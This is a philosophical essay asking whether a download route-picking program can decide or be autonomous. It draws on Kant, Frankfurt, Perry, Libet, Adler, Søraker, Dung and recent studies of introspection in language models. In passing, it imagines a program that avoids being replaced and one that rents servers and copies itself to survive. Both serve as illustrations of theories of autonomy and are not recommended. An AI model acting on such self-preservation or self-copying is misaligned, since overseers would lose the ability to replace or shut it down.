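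The programmer could try to supply what is missing by adding a test of whether a rule would work if everyone followed it. Suppose 100 copies of the route-picker start at the same moment. Mirrors A, B and C can send a total of 600, 1,000 and 400 MB per second respectively, and each divides its capacity equally among its users. If every copy uses B, the mirror with the most capacity, each copy gets 10 MB per second. If 30 use A, 50 use B and 20 use C, each copy gets 20 MB per second. A program could calculate this and adopt a rule that spreads the copies out.

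Thomas Powers proposed a "Kantian machine" based on Kant's requirement to act only on principles that one could will as universal laws without contradiction. Ruffo objects that Kant also requires us to treat people as ends, never merely as means, and to act out of duty. The improved route-picker would meet neither requirement. It makes room for other users because this shortens downloads, and it would stop if downloads no longer got shorter, like the shopkeeper with the tourist. To satisfy Kant, it would have to recognise that the other users have a claim on it, which is a much larger change than a better formula for download times.

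### Caring which desire wins

Harry Frankfurt's account of autonomy depends less on where a desire came from than on the person's attitude to it. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) explains that he thought autonomy required second-order desires, in which a person wants not just to do something but to have the desire to do it. The most important are what Frankfurt called second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire be the one that moves us to act.

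Frankfurt contrasts two drug addicts who both want the drug and want to abstain. One hates his addiction and wants the desire to abstain to win. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", doesn't care which desire wins.

The route-picker has only one goal, so unlike the wanton, it can't have a conflict between goals. The programmer could give it a second goal, such as not disrupting the user's video calls, and have it weigh the two. It would then be like the wanton, since nothing in it would favour either goal over the other. She could then add a rule that calls should take priority. If a badly set weight made the program choose speed anyway, it would record a failure and reduce the weight it gives to speed. This is a little like the unwilling addict deleting his dealer's phone number.

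Critics could say that the new rule is only one more goal, this one about weights. The philosopher Gary Watson raised a similar doubt about people. A desire about one's desires is still a desire, and it isn't obvious why it should represent what the whole person wants when the others don't.

Even if Frankfurt is right about autonomy, the route-picker may still decide. Frankfurt allowed that a wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants. A wanton addict who compares two dealers and goes to the nearer one has surely decided between them, even if he lacks free will in Frankfurt's sense. So being like a wanton doesn't prevent the route-picker from deciding.

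### Taking on someone else's goal

People often pursue goals that others have given them without losing their autonomy. Castelfranchi's *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) helps explain this by distinguishing executive autonomy, which concerns how to carry out a goal, from motivational autonomy, which requires goals of one's own. His later lecture slides, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), add that a system is always autonomous *from* something or someone, with respect to a particular goal in a particular context. In these terms, version 2 is autonomous from its user only in selecting a mirror.

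For Castelfranchi, an agent adopts someone else's goal when it acquires that goal because it believes the other person has it. Its motives for doing so can vary. A man whose colleague needs a lift to the airport may drive her there because he is fond of her, because she will cover his shift next week, or because they both have to catch the same flight. He may also refuse. The route-picker starts the download when asked, without any motive for accepting the request.

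To change this, the programmer could give the program standing goals, such as keeping the laptop's battery above 20 per cent and some disk space free. It would then accept a request only if the download was compatible with those goals. It might refuse to fetch a film when the battery was at 15 per cent. But this is closer to a veto than a motive, so the program would also need a goal that downloading served, such as keeping its user satisfied so that she didn't replace it.

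These standing goals would come from the programmer too. But in listing where goals come from, Castelfranchi puts those that evolution produced and those that an engineer designed under the same heading, "inborn/given". A baby's desire for milk therefore has the same kind of origin as the route-picker's aim of a short download. But the baby will later acquire new ends by learning, as a woman does when she takes up running to lose weight and keeps running after she has lost it because she has come to enjoy it. Version 3 learns how fast the mirrors are, but it cannot learn new ends.

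### Goals that come from staying alive

A bacterium's goals can seem more its own than a computer's. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as self-producing, or "autopoietic", systems. A cell's chemical reactions, for example, make the membrane that holds them together. On this approach, sugar is good for a bacterium because it helps the bacterium keep itself going, whatever anyone else wants. A slow download is bad for the route-picking program only by a standard that someone wrote into it, and the program's survival doesn't depend on how fast the download is.

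In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) define an autonomous system as one whose processes "actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions". Each process depends on others in the same system and would tend to run down without that organisation. They argue that if a designer has fully specified a system and it can't rebuild itself, it can only follow the laws in its design, however adaptive it may be.

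By this standard, no new formula would make the route-picker autonomous. Its designer would have to create conditions in which a system could form and maintain itself, although Di Paolo and Iizuka suggest that this might not require a complete artificial organism. For example, a program might rent its own server and pay the rent by fetching files for customers. If the server failed, the program would rent another and copy itself there. Slow downloads would be bad for the program itself, because customers would leave, the money would run out and the last copy would disappear.

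It is debatable whether this program would meet the definition. Its running, earning and copying depend on one another, but people make the chips and electricity it runs on. Living things also need supplies from outside, but they use those supplies to build their own bodies.

Maintaining oneself also isn't enough for deciding. Di Paolo and Iizuka accept that a self-sustaining cycle of chemical reactions can fit their definition, but they think a distinct, self-built body gives a basis for talking about behaviour and agency that such a cycle doesn't. Self-maintenance doesn't directly explain every human goal either. A hunger striker, for instance, damages his body in pursuit of his goal. Di Paolo and Iizuka can answer that metabolism makes some values possible without determining them, and that other processes, including social ones, may also sustain an identity.

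They also point out that people don't always go straight from one goal to the next. For example, someone puts down the page she is reading and looks around aimlessly. A car horn makes her look out of the window, she notices the neglected garden, and she goes out to work on it. The route-picker also has idle periods, but a passing event can't give it a new goal.

### Intentions that designers build in

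Deborah Johnson calls computers moral entities but not moral agents. She counts them as moral entities because designers and users put their intentions into them, and what they do can help or harm people. But they aren't agents, because they don't freely form intentions of their own. If the route-picker fetches a stolen database, the theft is part of a human action in which the program plays a real role.

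It seems that no change to the route-picker could satisfy Johnson, because any new rule would add another of the programmer's intentions. Her conclusion is only about moral agency, but the same reasoning might apply to decisions in general, so that an intention someone else put into a system could never be the system's own. If so, the many human intentions that come from other people would not be our own either.

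### People did not choose their ends either

The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses a series of imaginary cases to argue that people aren't morally responsible if ordinary causes determine what they do. In each case, a man called Plum kills someone for selfish reasons. He endorses the desire he acts on, and his reasoning can respond to reasons. What changes is how he came to reason so selfishly:

- Neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment.
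- Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly in most situations.
- His family and community trained him strictly to reason this way.
- Ordinary causes in a deterministic world made him reason this way.

Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that if Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists control him, he isn't responsible in the ordinary case either. We can use the same cases to test whether Plum's goals are his own. Someone who says that the programmed Plum's goals aren't his, because other people gave them to him, will have trouble explaining why the strictly trained Plum's goals are his.

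In 2012, by contrast, Benjamin Matheson argued that a programmed agent can be morally responsible if she meets the usual conditions for responsibility. He thought people resist this only because they imagine that the programming overrides a soul. He extended the argument to sufficiently complex machines.

If Matheson is right, having a programmer doesn't disqualify the route-picker as an autonomous agent. But unlike the programmed Plum, the route-picker can't consider reasons or endorse desires. The objection to calling it autonomous should therefore be that it lacks these abilities, regardless of who wrote its goal.

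List also denies that free agents must control everything that formed them. A judge who asks whether a woman signed a contract freely doesn't ask whether she chose her whole character. List applies a similar argument to corporations, which may seem to be puppets of their founders and directors. He cites Kendy Hess, who argues that corporations still act from their own "actional springs", or sources of action.

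One could reply that a programmer, unlike evolution, has a purpose in mind, but parents can have one too. Suppose a couple raise their son to take over the family shop. At thirty, he looks at other careers, thinks about what he wants from life and finds that he loves the shop. Although his parents had the idea before he was born, running the shop seems to be as much his own goal as nursing is for someone who left a family shop to become a nurse. In such cases, endorsing a goal appears to matter more than originating it.

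Endorsement may not be enough, though. As Formosa and colleagues explain, some philosophers object to Frankfurt's theory because an oppressive upbringing can shape even the desires that people endorse on reflection. Formosa and colleagues think current AI systems resemble people raised this way, since training imposes values on them that they can't critically revise.

This comparison supports the claim that such systems lack full autonomy, but it doesn't show that they can't decide. For example, a woman who grew up being told that her opinions don't count may have damaged autonomy as a result, but she still decides what to cook and which bus to take.

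### Could the program revise its own goal?

The programmer could let the route-picker change what it aims for. Suppose she replaces T(i) with

S(i) = T(i) + w × D(i)

where D(i) is the number of seconds for which using mirror i would disrupt a video call, and w is the weight the program gives to disruption. The program takes the mirror with the lowest score. At first w is 0.5, and it rises by 0.5 whenever the user cancels a download during a call.

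During one call, mirror A would take 60 seconds and disrupt the call for 40 of them. Mirror C would take 100 seconds without disrupting it. With w at 0.5, A scores 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 80 and C scores 100, so the program takes A. After two cancellations w is 1.5, A scores 120, and the program takes C. Unlike version 3, which changes only its estimates, this program has changed how it trades one goal, a fast download, against another, an undisrupted call.

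It did so by following a rule it was also given, which was to raise w by 0.5 after each cancellation. The programmer could let it revise that rule as well, but it would need a further rule for doing so. However many layers of rules she adds, the last one comes from her. *Autonomy*, a paper on designing agents that generate their own goals, accepts a similar stopping point. In its account, such an agent needs higher-order motivations that are "non-derivative", meaning they don't come from any other goal.

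People face the same regress. Suppose a lawyer gives up her ambition to become a partner because she rarely sees her friends. She has revised a goal by relying on how much she cares about friendship. To judge whether friendship deserves this importance, she would have to rely on something else she values. She can't have chosen all her values, because she needed some before she could choose any. So the regress doesn't show that the program lacks something people have.

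Still, the lawyer can question any of her values, though not all of them at once, while the program can never question the rule for raising w. She may later decide that she has let her friends take up too much of her life, and this time she may judge friendship by her ambition.

A programmer could remove this limitation by writing two rules that can each alter the other, but the rules wouldn't yet be values that someone weighs against each other. The lawyer changes her mind because she takes something to be a reason for it, whereas in the program a cancellation triggers an addition to w. Di Paolo and Iizuka give a related warning from their work with simulated robots. They modelled an agent that could give itself instructions, and they think its fragility shows that autonomy isn't a function one can add to a system. They had more success with a model in which the agent's preferences and its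 lower-level processes constrained one another.

### Acting only in collaboration with people

A computer still depends on people after they give it a goal. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) argues that self-driving cars are agents, but that they act in collaboration with the people who start and supervise them. A car pursues a destination, responds to its surroundings and follows traffic rules. But the traveller chooses the destination, designers and lawmakers set safety standards, and someone can always take over, stop the car or update its software.

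Nyholm compares the car with a small child. A child who plays with her toys because she wants to is acting individually, even if her parents are watching. If a parent tells her to rake leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, the two are collaborating, although the child may do most of the work. The route-picker is like the child raking leaves, because the user starts each download and can cancel it, and the programmer can change how the program works.

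But the child is equally capable of deciding in both cases. She may decide which corner of the lawn to start in, and that decision is hers even though raking was her father's idea. So even if Nyholm's argument shows that the route-picker doesn't act independently, it doesn't follow that the route-picker doesn't decide. Nyholm also limits his claim to systems that people can control or update, which he contrasts with a military robot that magically appears on a battlefield and joins in the fighting. In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, de Jong (2019) allows that Nyholm may be right that automated cars don't act on their own, but disputes his conclusion about responsibility.

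List discusses Nyholm's claim when he considers systems that do nothing until someone prompts them. He replies that a system may be an agent only while it is carrying out a task, just as a hibernating animal's agency is dormant until spring. This is a good answer to the objection that a person has to start the system, but it doesn't address whose goal the system serves. The animal looks for its own food when it wakes, whereas the car, once started, drives someone else to the shops.

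List adds that the capacity for initiative depends on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are. His example is a military drone that patrols a coastline for a long period and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. A route-picker instructed to keep a folder up to date for a year would have a little of this capacity. It might start hundreds of downloads without another request, but Nyholm could still call each one a collaboration, as long as the user could turn the program off.

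## What would self-awareness add?

A route-picker that keeps a folder up to date for a year would benefit from information about its own computer as well as the mirrors. Versions 2 and 3 measure only how fast data arrive, which depends on both ends of the connection. Suppose the user's laptop is busy exporting a video and can handle only 5 MB of incoming data per second. Version 2 then measures 5 MB per second from each of A, B and C, and its figures don't show that the laptop is causing the delay. The programmer could add self-monitoring by making the program measure the processor's load too, and postpone large downloads until the load drops below 90 per cent.

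Some engineers call this self-awareness. In Serious Science's *Self-aware Networks*, the computer scientist Erol Gelenbe explains how his "self-aware" networks find better paths when traffic changes. Ordinary packets carry the data, while a minority of "smart packets" explore the network. Acknowledgement packets bring the information from the smart packets back to the sender, which uses it to route the ordinary packets.

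Each junction also contains a neural network, which Gelenbe calls an oracle, that learns from passing packets which next step has worked well. Suppose data take 90 milliseconds over a path with three junctions and 40 over a path with five. The oracles come to favour the path with five. If that path fills up too, later smart packets detect the delay and the sender's instructions change again.

A goal function defines good performance, which may mean speed, few lost packets, low energy use or some mixture of these. Gelenbe says that a self-aware system optimises its own objective rather than one imposed from outside. But he also says each oracle receives the goal function, and presumably an engineer chose between speed and energy use. The network can adapt to its own condition without any part of it representing that condition as its *own*.

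### Realising that it is me

A case that the philosopher John Perry described in 1979 shows what is missing. As Ward (2025) retells it in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Perry sees that someone in a shop is leaving a trail of sugar, then realises that he is the one making the mess. Before that, he could believe that the shopper with the leaking bag was making a mess. That belief was about him, but it gave him no reason to look in his own trolley because he did not know he was that shopper.

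Perry called the "I" in "I am making a mess" an essential indexical. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", which refers to different things depending on who uses it, where and when. This one is essential because no name or description can replace it when we explain why he stops to deal with the bag. If he had forgotten his name, believing that John Perry was making a mess wouldn't make him stop.

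Something similar can happen to a computer. Suppose an office's log of network problems shows that computer 14 is using most of the shared connection. The route-picker on computer 14 reads the log. It also finds that every mirror is slow, so it opens more test connections to look for a faster one, which slows the shared connection further. The route-picker has the relevant fact about itself, but the fact has no effect on what it does.

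The programmer can fix this with one line of code that slows the download if the number in the log matches the computer's own number. Ward points out that knowledge of one's own position affects behaviour, so it may be possible to test for that knowledge. His example is an AI system that has the information that certain systems should send users regular updates, but not that it is one of them, and so may send none. The repaired route-picker would pass a test of this sort for knowledge of its own position.

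But the repair works only for entries in that log. If a colleague wrote to everyone, "Whoever is downloading that enormous film, please stop", the program would carry on. Once Perry realises that he is the one spilling sugar, he can also apologise to the staff and pay for the sugar, without anyone having prepared him to do either.

People can be aware of their own mental states as well as of things around them. According to the philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious when the person in it has a suitable thought that she is in it. Suppose a woman drives to work while planning a party. She must see the red light, because she stops at it, but she may not notice herself seeing it. On this theory, her seeing becomes conscious when she has a thought such as "I am seeing a red light". That thought needn't itself be conscious, or she would need another thought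 about it, and so on without end. Critics object that a newborn baby seems able to feel pain without having any thoughts about its own states.

The theory requires a thought *about* a state, and a measurement that varies with the state may not be such a thought. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) explain the difference by comparing two kinds of program. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Version 2 uses the value 20 as B's speed. A reflective version might register that this value is a twenty-second-old estimate from one small sample, and therefore measure again.

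A computer's report about itself doesn't show which kind of program produced it. The programmer could make the computer display "I am overloaded" whenever its load passes 90 per cent, and the message would be reliably true. Singh and colleagues warn that a threshold like this can produce the same reports as real self-monitoring, by which they mean more than measuring a state and using the result. Even the reflective route-picker might not satisfy Rosenthal's theory, which is about mental states. Someone who denies that an estimate of B's speed is a belief will also deny that a description of that estimate is a thought about a belief.

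### Does deciding require self-awareness?

In 2012, Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby made self-conscious awareness a requirement for being a moral agent. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong dose can't answer for it unless she recognises that she gave it. Recording her name beside the error, as a hospital computer or a sheet of paper can, doesn't require self-awareness. The nurse's case is a reason to think that responsibility does, but most decisions about download routes involve little or no responsibility.

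One could extend the requirement to every decision by arguing that deciding always involves a thought about oneself. A woman who decides to catch the 8.15 train decides that *she* will catch it, and she couldn't do this without some idea of herself.

But she seems to need that idea only because someone else might be the one to go. If she and a colleague are deciding which of them should visit a client, she has to keep track of which one she is. A dog that leaves an empty bowl for a full one needn't represent which dog it is, because whatever it does, it will be the one that eats. The same is true of Version 2, whose instructions always operate the computer it is running on. The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that self-representation is necessary for deciding who does what.

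List argues that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. It isn't necessary, because we can conceive of a "philosophical zombie", a being that has no experiences but still pursues goals, has alternatives and controls its actions. It isn't sufficient, because a being could have experiences without choosing or controlling anything. List accepts that people and other complex animals may well have both, but he thinks the connection is a fact about such creatures and not part of what free will is.

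List's conclusion depends partly on his definitions. Some philosophers hold that nothing can have beliefs or goals without being conscious, but List sets their view aside because he prefers definitions that assume little. He is also writing about experience, which is different from the ability to think of oneself as oneself. But none of his three conditions includes that ability, so a system could meet them without it. His reason for denying free will to simple optimisers doesn't involve self-awareness.

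### When people become aware of their choices

Some experiments bear on whether people must be aware of a choice before making it. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, asked participants to make a simple hand movement whenever they felt like it. The researchers recorded the electrical activity of the participants' brains and averaged the recordings over many movements. The participants also watched a spot circle a screen like a clock hand, and reported where it was when they first felt the urge to move.

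A slow change in the brain's electrical activity, the readiness potential, began before the movements. *Volition and the Brain*, which revisits the experiment, puts the start of this change at an average of 635 milliseconds before the movement, with a range from 1,200 to 225. Libet's later summary, *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), puts it at 550 milliseconds. Participants reported feeling the urge to move only about 200 milliseconds before the movement, so on either average the readiness potential began at least a third of a second before the felt urge. The same order appeared even in series where participants said that all 40 movements had been spontaneous.

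Libet concluded that the brain initiates such movements unconsciously. He still gave consciousness a smaller role, because a person who feels the urge 200 milliseconds before moving has time to cancel the movement. In a passage quoted in the lecture slides *Am I free?*, the 1983 paper extends the finding only to other fairly spontaneous acts that people perform without deliberating or planning. *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* quotes Libet's later, broader suggestion that the findings may apply to all consciously intended acts.

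In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered a different explanation of the readiness potential. They proposed that brain activity rises and falls at random, that the instruction to move at some point keeps it fairly close to a threshold, and that the person moves when a random rise carries it across. Suppose someone records the water level beside a low harbour wall and averages the recordings from the minute before each wave that spills over. The average will climb steadily towards the spill, even though no process was preparing the spill, because she selected only the minutes that ended in one. Averaging brain activity from before each movement could produce a readiness potential in the same way.

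The model also predicts that when people have to press a button as soon as they hear a sound, those whose activity happens to be near the threshold will respond fastest. Their recordings should show a slow build-up that began before the sound, even though they couldn't know it was coming and weren't preparing to move. According to *Free Will and Neuroscience*, a second experiment confirmed this. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* adds that the model places the decision to move about 150 milliseconds before the movement. That is close to when participants say they felt the urge, so if the model is right, their awareness may not have come late.

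If Libet's interpretation is right, a participant who moves his hand may have decided to move before he was aware of it, in which case a decision doesn't require prior awareness. Or he may have decided nothing at that moment, and his real decision was to take part in the experiment and follow its instructions, which he was presumably well aware of. The second description seems natural, because he had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. If it is right, many small everyday choices may not be decisions either.

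The psychologist Daniel Wegner went further than Libet and claimed that conscious intentions never help cause the corresponding actions. If he were right, being aware of a decision would contribute nothing to it, and the argument for a deep difference would lose one of its two requirements for a person's decisions. But hand movements are poor evidence for such a general claim. A woman considering a job offer for two weeks consciously compares salaries, talks to her husband and changes her mind twice, and the experiments didn't test decisions like hers.

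Libet's veto may support the view that a decision requires only the ability to stop and reconsider. The participant has that ability for a fifth of a second, even when he doesn't use it. But the veto itself may not begin consciously, since a decision to cancel might also start in the brain before the person is aware of it.

In Schurger and colleagues' model, the exact moment when a participant moves depends largely on noise, while Version 2's choice of mirror depends on which one is fastest. In this one respect, the computer's choice is more closely connected to its goal than the participant's timing is to his.

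### Language models that describe themselves

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a useful comparison because they often produce sentences about themselves. Ward proposes that an AI system could be a person only if it had agency, the ability to ascribe mental states to others, and self-awareness. He divides self-awareness into knowing facts about oneself, knowing that those facts apply to oneself, introspection, and self-reflection, which includes evaluating one's own values and changing as a result. He finds the evidence on language models inconclusive. They showed some signs of the first three, but he knew of no study that had tested them for self-reflection.

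Introspection is difficult to test in language models because they learn from texts in which people describe their own minds. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, says this gives them "a playbook" for acting like introspective agents, whether or not they are. He therefore recorded the pattern of internal activity that a word such as "bread" produces, added it while the model answered a question, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found modest detection rates and no false alarms in openly available models, but only after the later stages of training. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues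 (2026) raised detection in another such model from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent by first giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

It is less clear what the models detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could often tell that something was unusual but couldn't name the concept, and guessed common words such as "apple". When Singh and colleagues used an ordinary written instruction to make models obsessed with a concept, several models often classified this as an injected thought. Some self-reports don't require access to internal states. In *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), models reported their "temperature", a setting that controls how random their output is, based on the style of their own text, and a different model could infer it from the text just as well. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*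 (2026) avoids this problem by changing a model's internal activity while leaving the visible text the same. But the ability may be narrow even where it exists. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected pain state that changed a model's behaviour, but the model didn't report it more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

### Asking whether to act on the goal

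A system can choose well while describing its choices badly. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a language model to choose for fictitious characters, for example between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other features. Each character had hidden preferences, which the model could learn only from examples of choices. Early in training, the preferences implied by the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden ones, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers asked how much weight it gave each feature, its answers had a correlation of only 0.25 with its actual choices. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself.

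People make similar mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes classic experiments in which participants confidently gave reasons that had demonstrably not caused their choices. A man may believe he chose his washing machine because it was quiet when he really chose it because it was cheap, but he still made a choice. If he discovers the real reason, he can ask whether price should matter so much to him, and he may choose differently next time.

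Self-awareness would change little about a download once the goal was settled. If the user wants the film as soon as possible, thinking about oneself provides no reason to choose a slower mirror over the fastest one. But self-awareness could affect whether someone adopts that goal in the first place. Suppose a student comparing mirrors realises that she wants the film mainly because she is avoiding an essay. She might then ask whether to download the film at all, and decide not to.

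To assess whether the film was worth having, the route-picker would have to represent a short download as a goal it has, and recognise that it could abandon that goal. It would also need a reason for or against the download, which self-awareness alone wouldn't provide. The student might know that she was avoiding her essay and watch the film anyway, or, like Frankfurt's wanton, not care which desire she acted on. The programmer could write a rule that blocks films on the night before a deadline, but the program would still not have assessed whether the film was worth having, and it would let the student download a video game to put off her essay.

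## Is the difference one of kind or of degree?

Unlike the route-picker, the student can ask whether the film is worth downloading. Anyone who claims that this makes them different in kind as deciders has to show that the program lacks the ability altogether and that the ability matters to deciding.

Pointing out what the two have in common doesn't refute this. The philosopher Mortimer Adler, who spent decades comparing humans with other animals, explains in *Intellect* (reprinted in 2020) that two things differ in kind if one has a single property the other lacks, however many properties they share. Finding more properties that only one of them has makes us surer that they differ in kind, but doesn't make the difference larger.

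### Superficial and radical differences

Adler calls a difference in kind superficial if an underlying difference in degree causes it. We can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale steam, but all three consist of the same molecules, which move differently. In his 1967 book, which Economos (1968) discusses in *Identity and "The Difference"*, he says that such differences depend on a "critical threshold in a continuum of degrees". He calls a difference in kind radical if no such threshold explains it, and only apparent if it is a large difference in degree with nothing in between. If everyone between 1.5 and 1.9 metres tall disappeared, the remaining people would form two groups that still differed only in degree.

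Suppose the student's ability to question her goal comes entirely from the complexity of her brain. The route-picker still lacks that ability, so the two still differ in kind. The premise that people consist of mechanisms could therefore show, at most, that the difference is superficial, not that it is one of degree. A superficial difference can still matter a great deal, as the difference between water and ice does to someone crossing a frozen lake.

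Adler thought that humans differ radically from everything else on earth. One of his arguments, outlined in the lecture *Man and machine, part 1* (1966), is that concepts are universal, whereas everything material is particular. The concept of a triangle covers every triangle, while any triangle on paper has one particular size and shape. He concluded that conceptual thought needs a brain but also something immaterial. Economos replies that a person can think about a universal through particular brain states, just as she can use a word by making one particular sound. This is a strong reply, because a brain state doesn't have to be universal to represent something universal.

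Adler relied mainly on a second argument, taken from Descartes, that no machine could hold a conversation as people do because matter can't think. In *Man and machine, part 2*, Adler proposes to test this with Turing's game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. If a machine played as well as a person, he would accept that matter can think, since the machine's builders had put only material parts into it. Repeated failures would make a radical difference more probable but wouldn't prove it.

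He excluded fully programmed computers from the test because their programs determine what they do. The machine had to learn from experience, be teachable and make errors that no mechanical fault fully explains. Version 2 therefore doesn't qualify. Version 3 partly qualifies, because it learns and because no mechanical fault explains why it keeps returning to mirror B after B has slowed down. But it can learn only three speeds, and it can't hold a conversation.

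Chatbots are much better candidates. Ward questions whether language models use language as people do, because people learn it by interacting physically with others in a shared world. Adler can't easily appeal to this, because he asked only for the same performance, however the machine achieved it. He compared machines to aeroplanes, which fly differently from birds. If a chatbot plays the game well enough, he has to accept that the difference between people and machines in general is superficial, even though the route-picker still couldn't play at all.

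Economos also shows that Adler's definitions are too broad. Under them, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, and every object differs radically from every other because no two occupy exactly the same place. Adler therefore needs to count only relevant properties.

The word "radical" raises a further problem. A radio receives broadcasts because it has a circuit that a kettle lacks, and no single quantity that both have in different amounts seems to explain this. By Adler's definition the difference looks radical, though nobody thinks a radio contains anything immaterial. Adler would probably look for an underlying difference in degree, since he was fairly confident that someone could find one for anything simpler than a human being. But if every difference in how atoms are arranged counts as one of degree, calling a difference in kind "superficial" means little more than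 calling it physical.

The route-picker and the student seem to differ in kind, as the kettle and the radio do. Giving version 2 three million mirrors and a processor a thousand times as fast would bring it no closer to evaluating whether the film was worth having. That would require a different design, which could still be entirely physical.

### Do we need the same explanations?

The historian Bruce Mazlish thought the supposed gap between people and machines would close. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his 1993 book, *The Fourth Discontinuity*, he held that the two differ only in degree. He compared this with three earlier shocks to human pride: Copernicus removed the earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed people among the animals, and Freud argued that much of the mind is unconscious. Kirkus Reviews called the book provocative but finally unconvincing. The three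 earlier shocks don't establish that people and machines differ only in degree. That claim needs evidence about machines, and Darwin's evidence was about living things.

In 2012, the philosopher Johnny Søraker tried to make Mazlish's idea of continuity more precise. He took it to mean that two things are continuous if the same scientific framework can explain both, and he objected that this standard is too easy to meet. Physics can perhaps explain everything in principle, in which case people are continuous with light bulbs and clouds.

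Søraker's alternative is that two kinds of thing are continuous if and only if we need the same set of "levels of explanation", such as physics or psychology, to understand them adequately. His examples compare humans with animals and intelligent machines. His test gives the following result for version 2 and a person, using four levels that he offers as placeholders.

| Level of explanation | Version 2 | Person |
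|---|---|---|
| Psychological: beliefs, wishes, reasons | Not needed | Needed |
| Behaviourist: learning through reward and punishment | Not needed | Needed |
| Computational: rules for processing information | Needed | Needed |
| Physical: matter and energy | Needed | Needed |

An engineer needs physics to understand why a broken cable stops a download, and the formula to understand why version 2 leaves B for A. Beliefs and wishes add nothing to the formula's predictions. We explain why the student gives up the film by mentioning her essay and what she thinks about avoiding it. Past rewards and punishments may explain why she avoids a café where she once fell ill. These explanations differ from those we use for version 2, so version 2 and the student are discontinuous.

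If no amount of physics could explain the student's thoughts, as Adler believed, we need psychology in principle, and Søraker calls the discontinuity ontological. If physics could explain them but the explanation would be too long to use, we need psychology only in practice, and the discontinuity is epistemological, meaning that it concerns what we can know and explain.

This is a problem for a materialist. If physics can in principle explain everything, neither the student nor the program strictly needs any other level of explanation, and both are again continuous with light bulbs. Søraker criticized Mazlish for this result. The practical version avoids it, but its answer depends on who is explaining. Dennett's Martians, who can predict people from physics alone, would put the student and version 2 in the same class.

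Søraker accepts that continuities can change as science advances. He describes a "downgrading" of people if brain science made psychology unnecessary for understanding them, and an "upgrading" of machines if they became so complex that we needed psychology to understand them. He thought a smaller upgrading had already happened by 2012, because we often can't explain a complex neural network's outputs from the numbers inside it, but can from how people trained it. He concluded that, in practice, we need the same levels to understand such machines as to understand non-human animals.

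Both kinds of change show that the criterion, though useful for comparing the explanations we need, is less reliable as a guide to what a system can do. Downgrading the student would make her differ from the route-picker only in degree, even though neither of them had changed and she could still ask whether to watch the film. And a neural network that picks mirrors could rank with a dog just because its workings are hard to understand.

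### Five dimensions of agency

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, compares what systems can do, but not on a single scale. He describes each system by a profile on five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness.** At a minimum, a system aims for some state in many situations and keeps aiming for it when something interferes. A chess program qualifies and a pocket calculator doesn't. At a higher level, the system represents how valuable an outcome is separately from which actions lead to it, and uses both to choose.
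- **Autonomy.** The system can start acting without anyone's prompting. It has more autonomy if it relies on what it has learned and can develop goals its designer didn't give it. This is closer to operational than to self-governing autonomy.
- **Efficacy.** The system affects the world without needing someone else to carry out its actions.
- **Planning.** The system makes choices that depend on one another over time, because it has learned that one step is useful for making a later one possible.
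- **Intentionality.** The system acts for reasons. Dung thinks it is enough for this that a system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them.

He regards goal-directedness as basic, since a system without goals would have nothing to plan for. The other four can vary separately. For example, a person who can move only her eyes may plan and reflect as well as anyone, but her efficacy is low.

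A language-model agent of 2026 falls between the route-picker and a person. It combines a language model with tools for tasks such as searching the internet and running programs. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that users often can't specify every step in advance, so a system with agency has to find the plans and sub-goals that lead to the end they give it. If a user tells the agent, "Get me this dataset," it might find that the official link is dead, locate another copy in forty parts, write a short program to join them, and check that no rows are missing.

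Dung doesn't rate a route-picker, but his definitions suggest these profiles.

| Dimension | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Language-model agent | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | None | Low | Low | Fairly high | High |
| Autonomy | None | None | None, though it learns a little | Mixed | High |
| Efficacy | None | Low | Low | Moderate | Usually high |
| Planning | None | None | None | Moderate | High |
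| Intentionality | None | None | None | Disputed | High |

Version 1 requests the file from A whatever happens, so it resembles the calculator. Version 2 keeps aiming for a short download when the speeds change. Its efficacy score is low but above zero because it changes what is on a disk without the user's help, which a chatbot that only returns text can't do.

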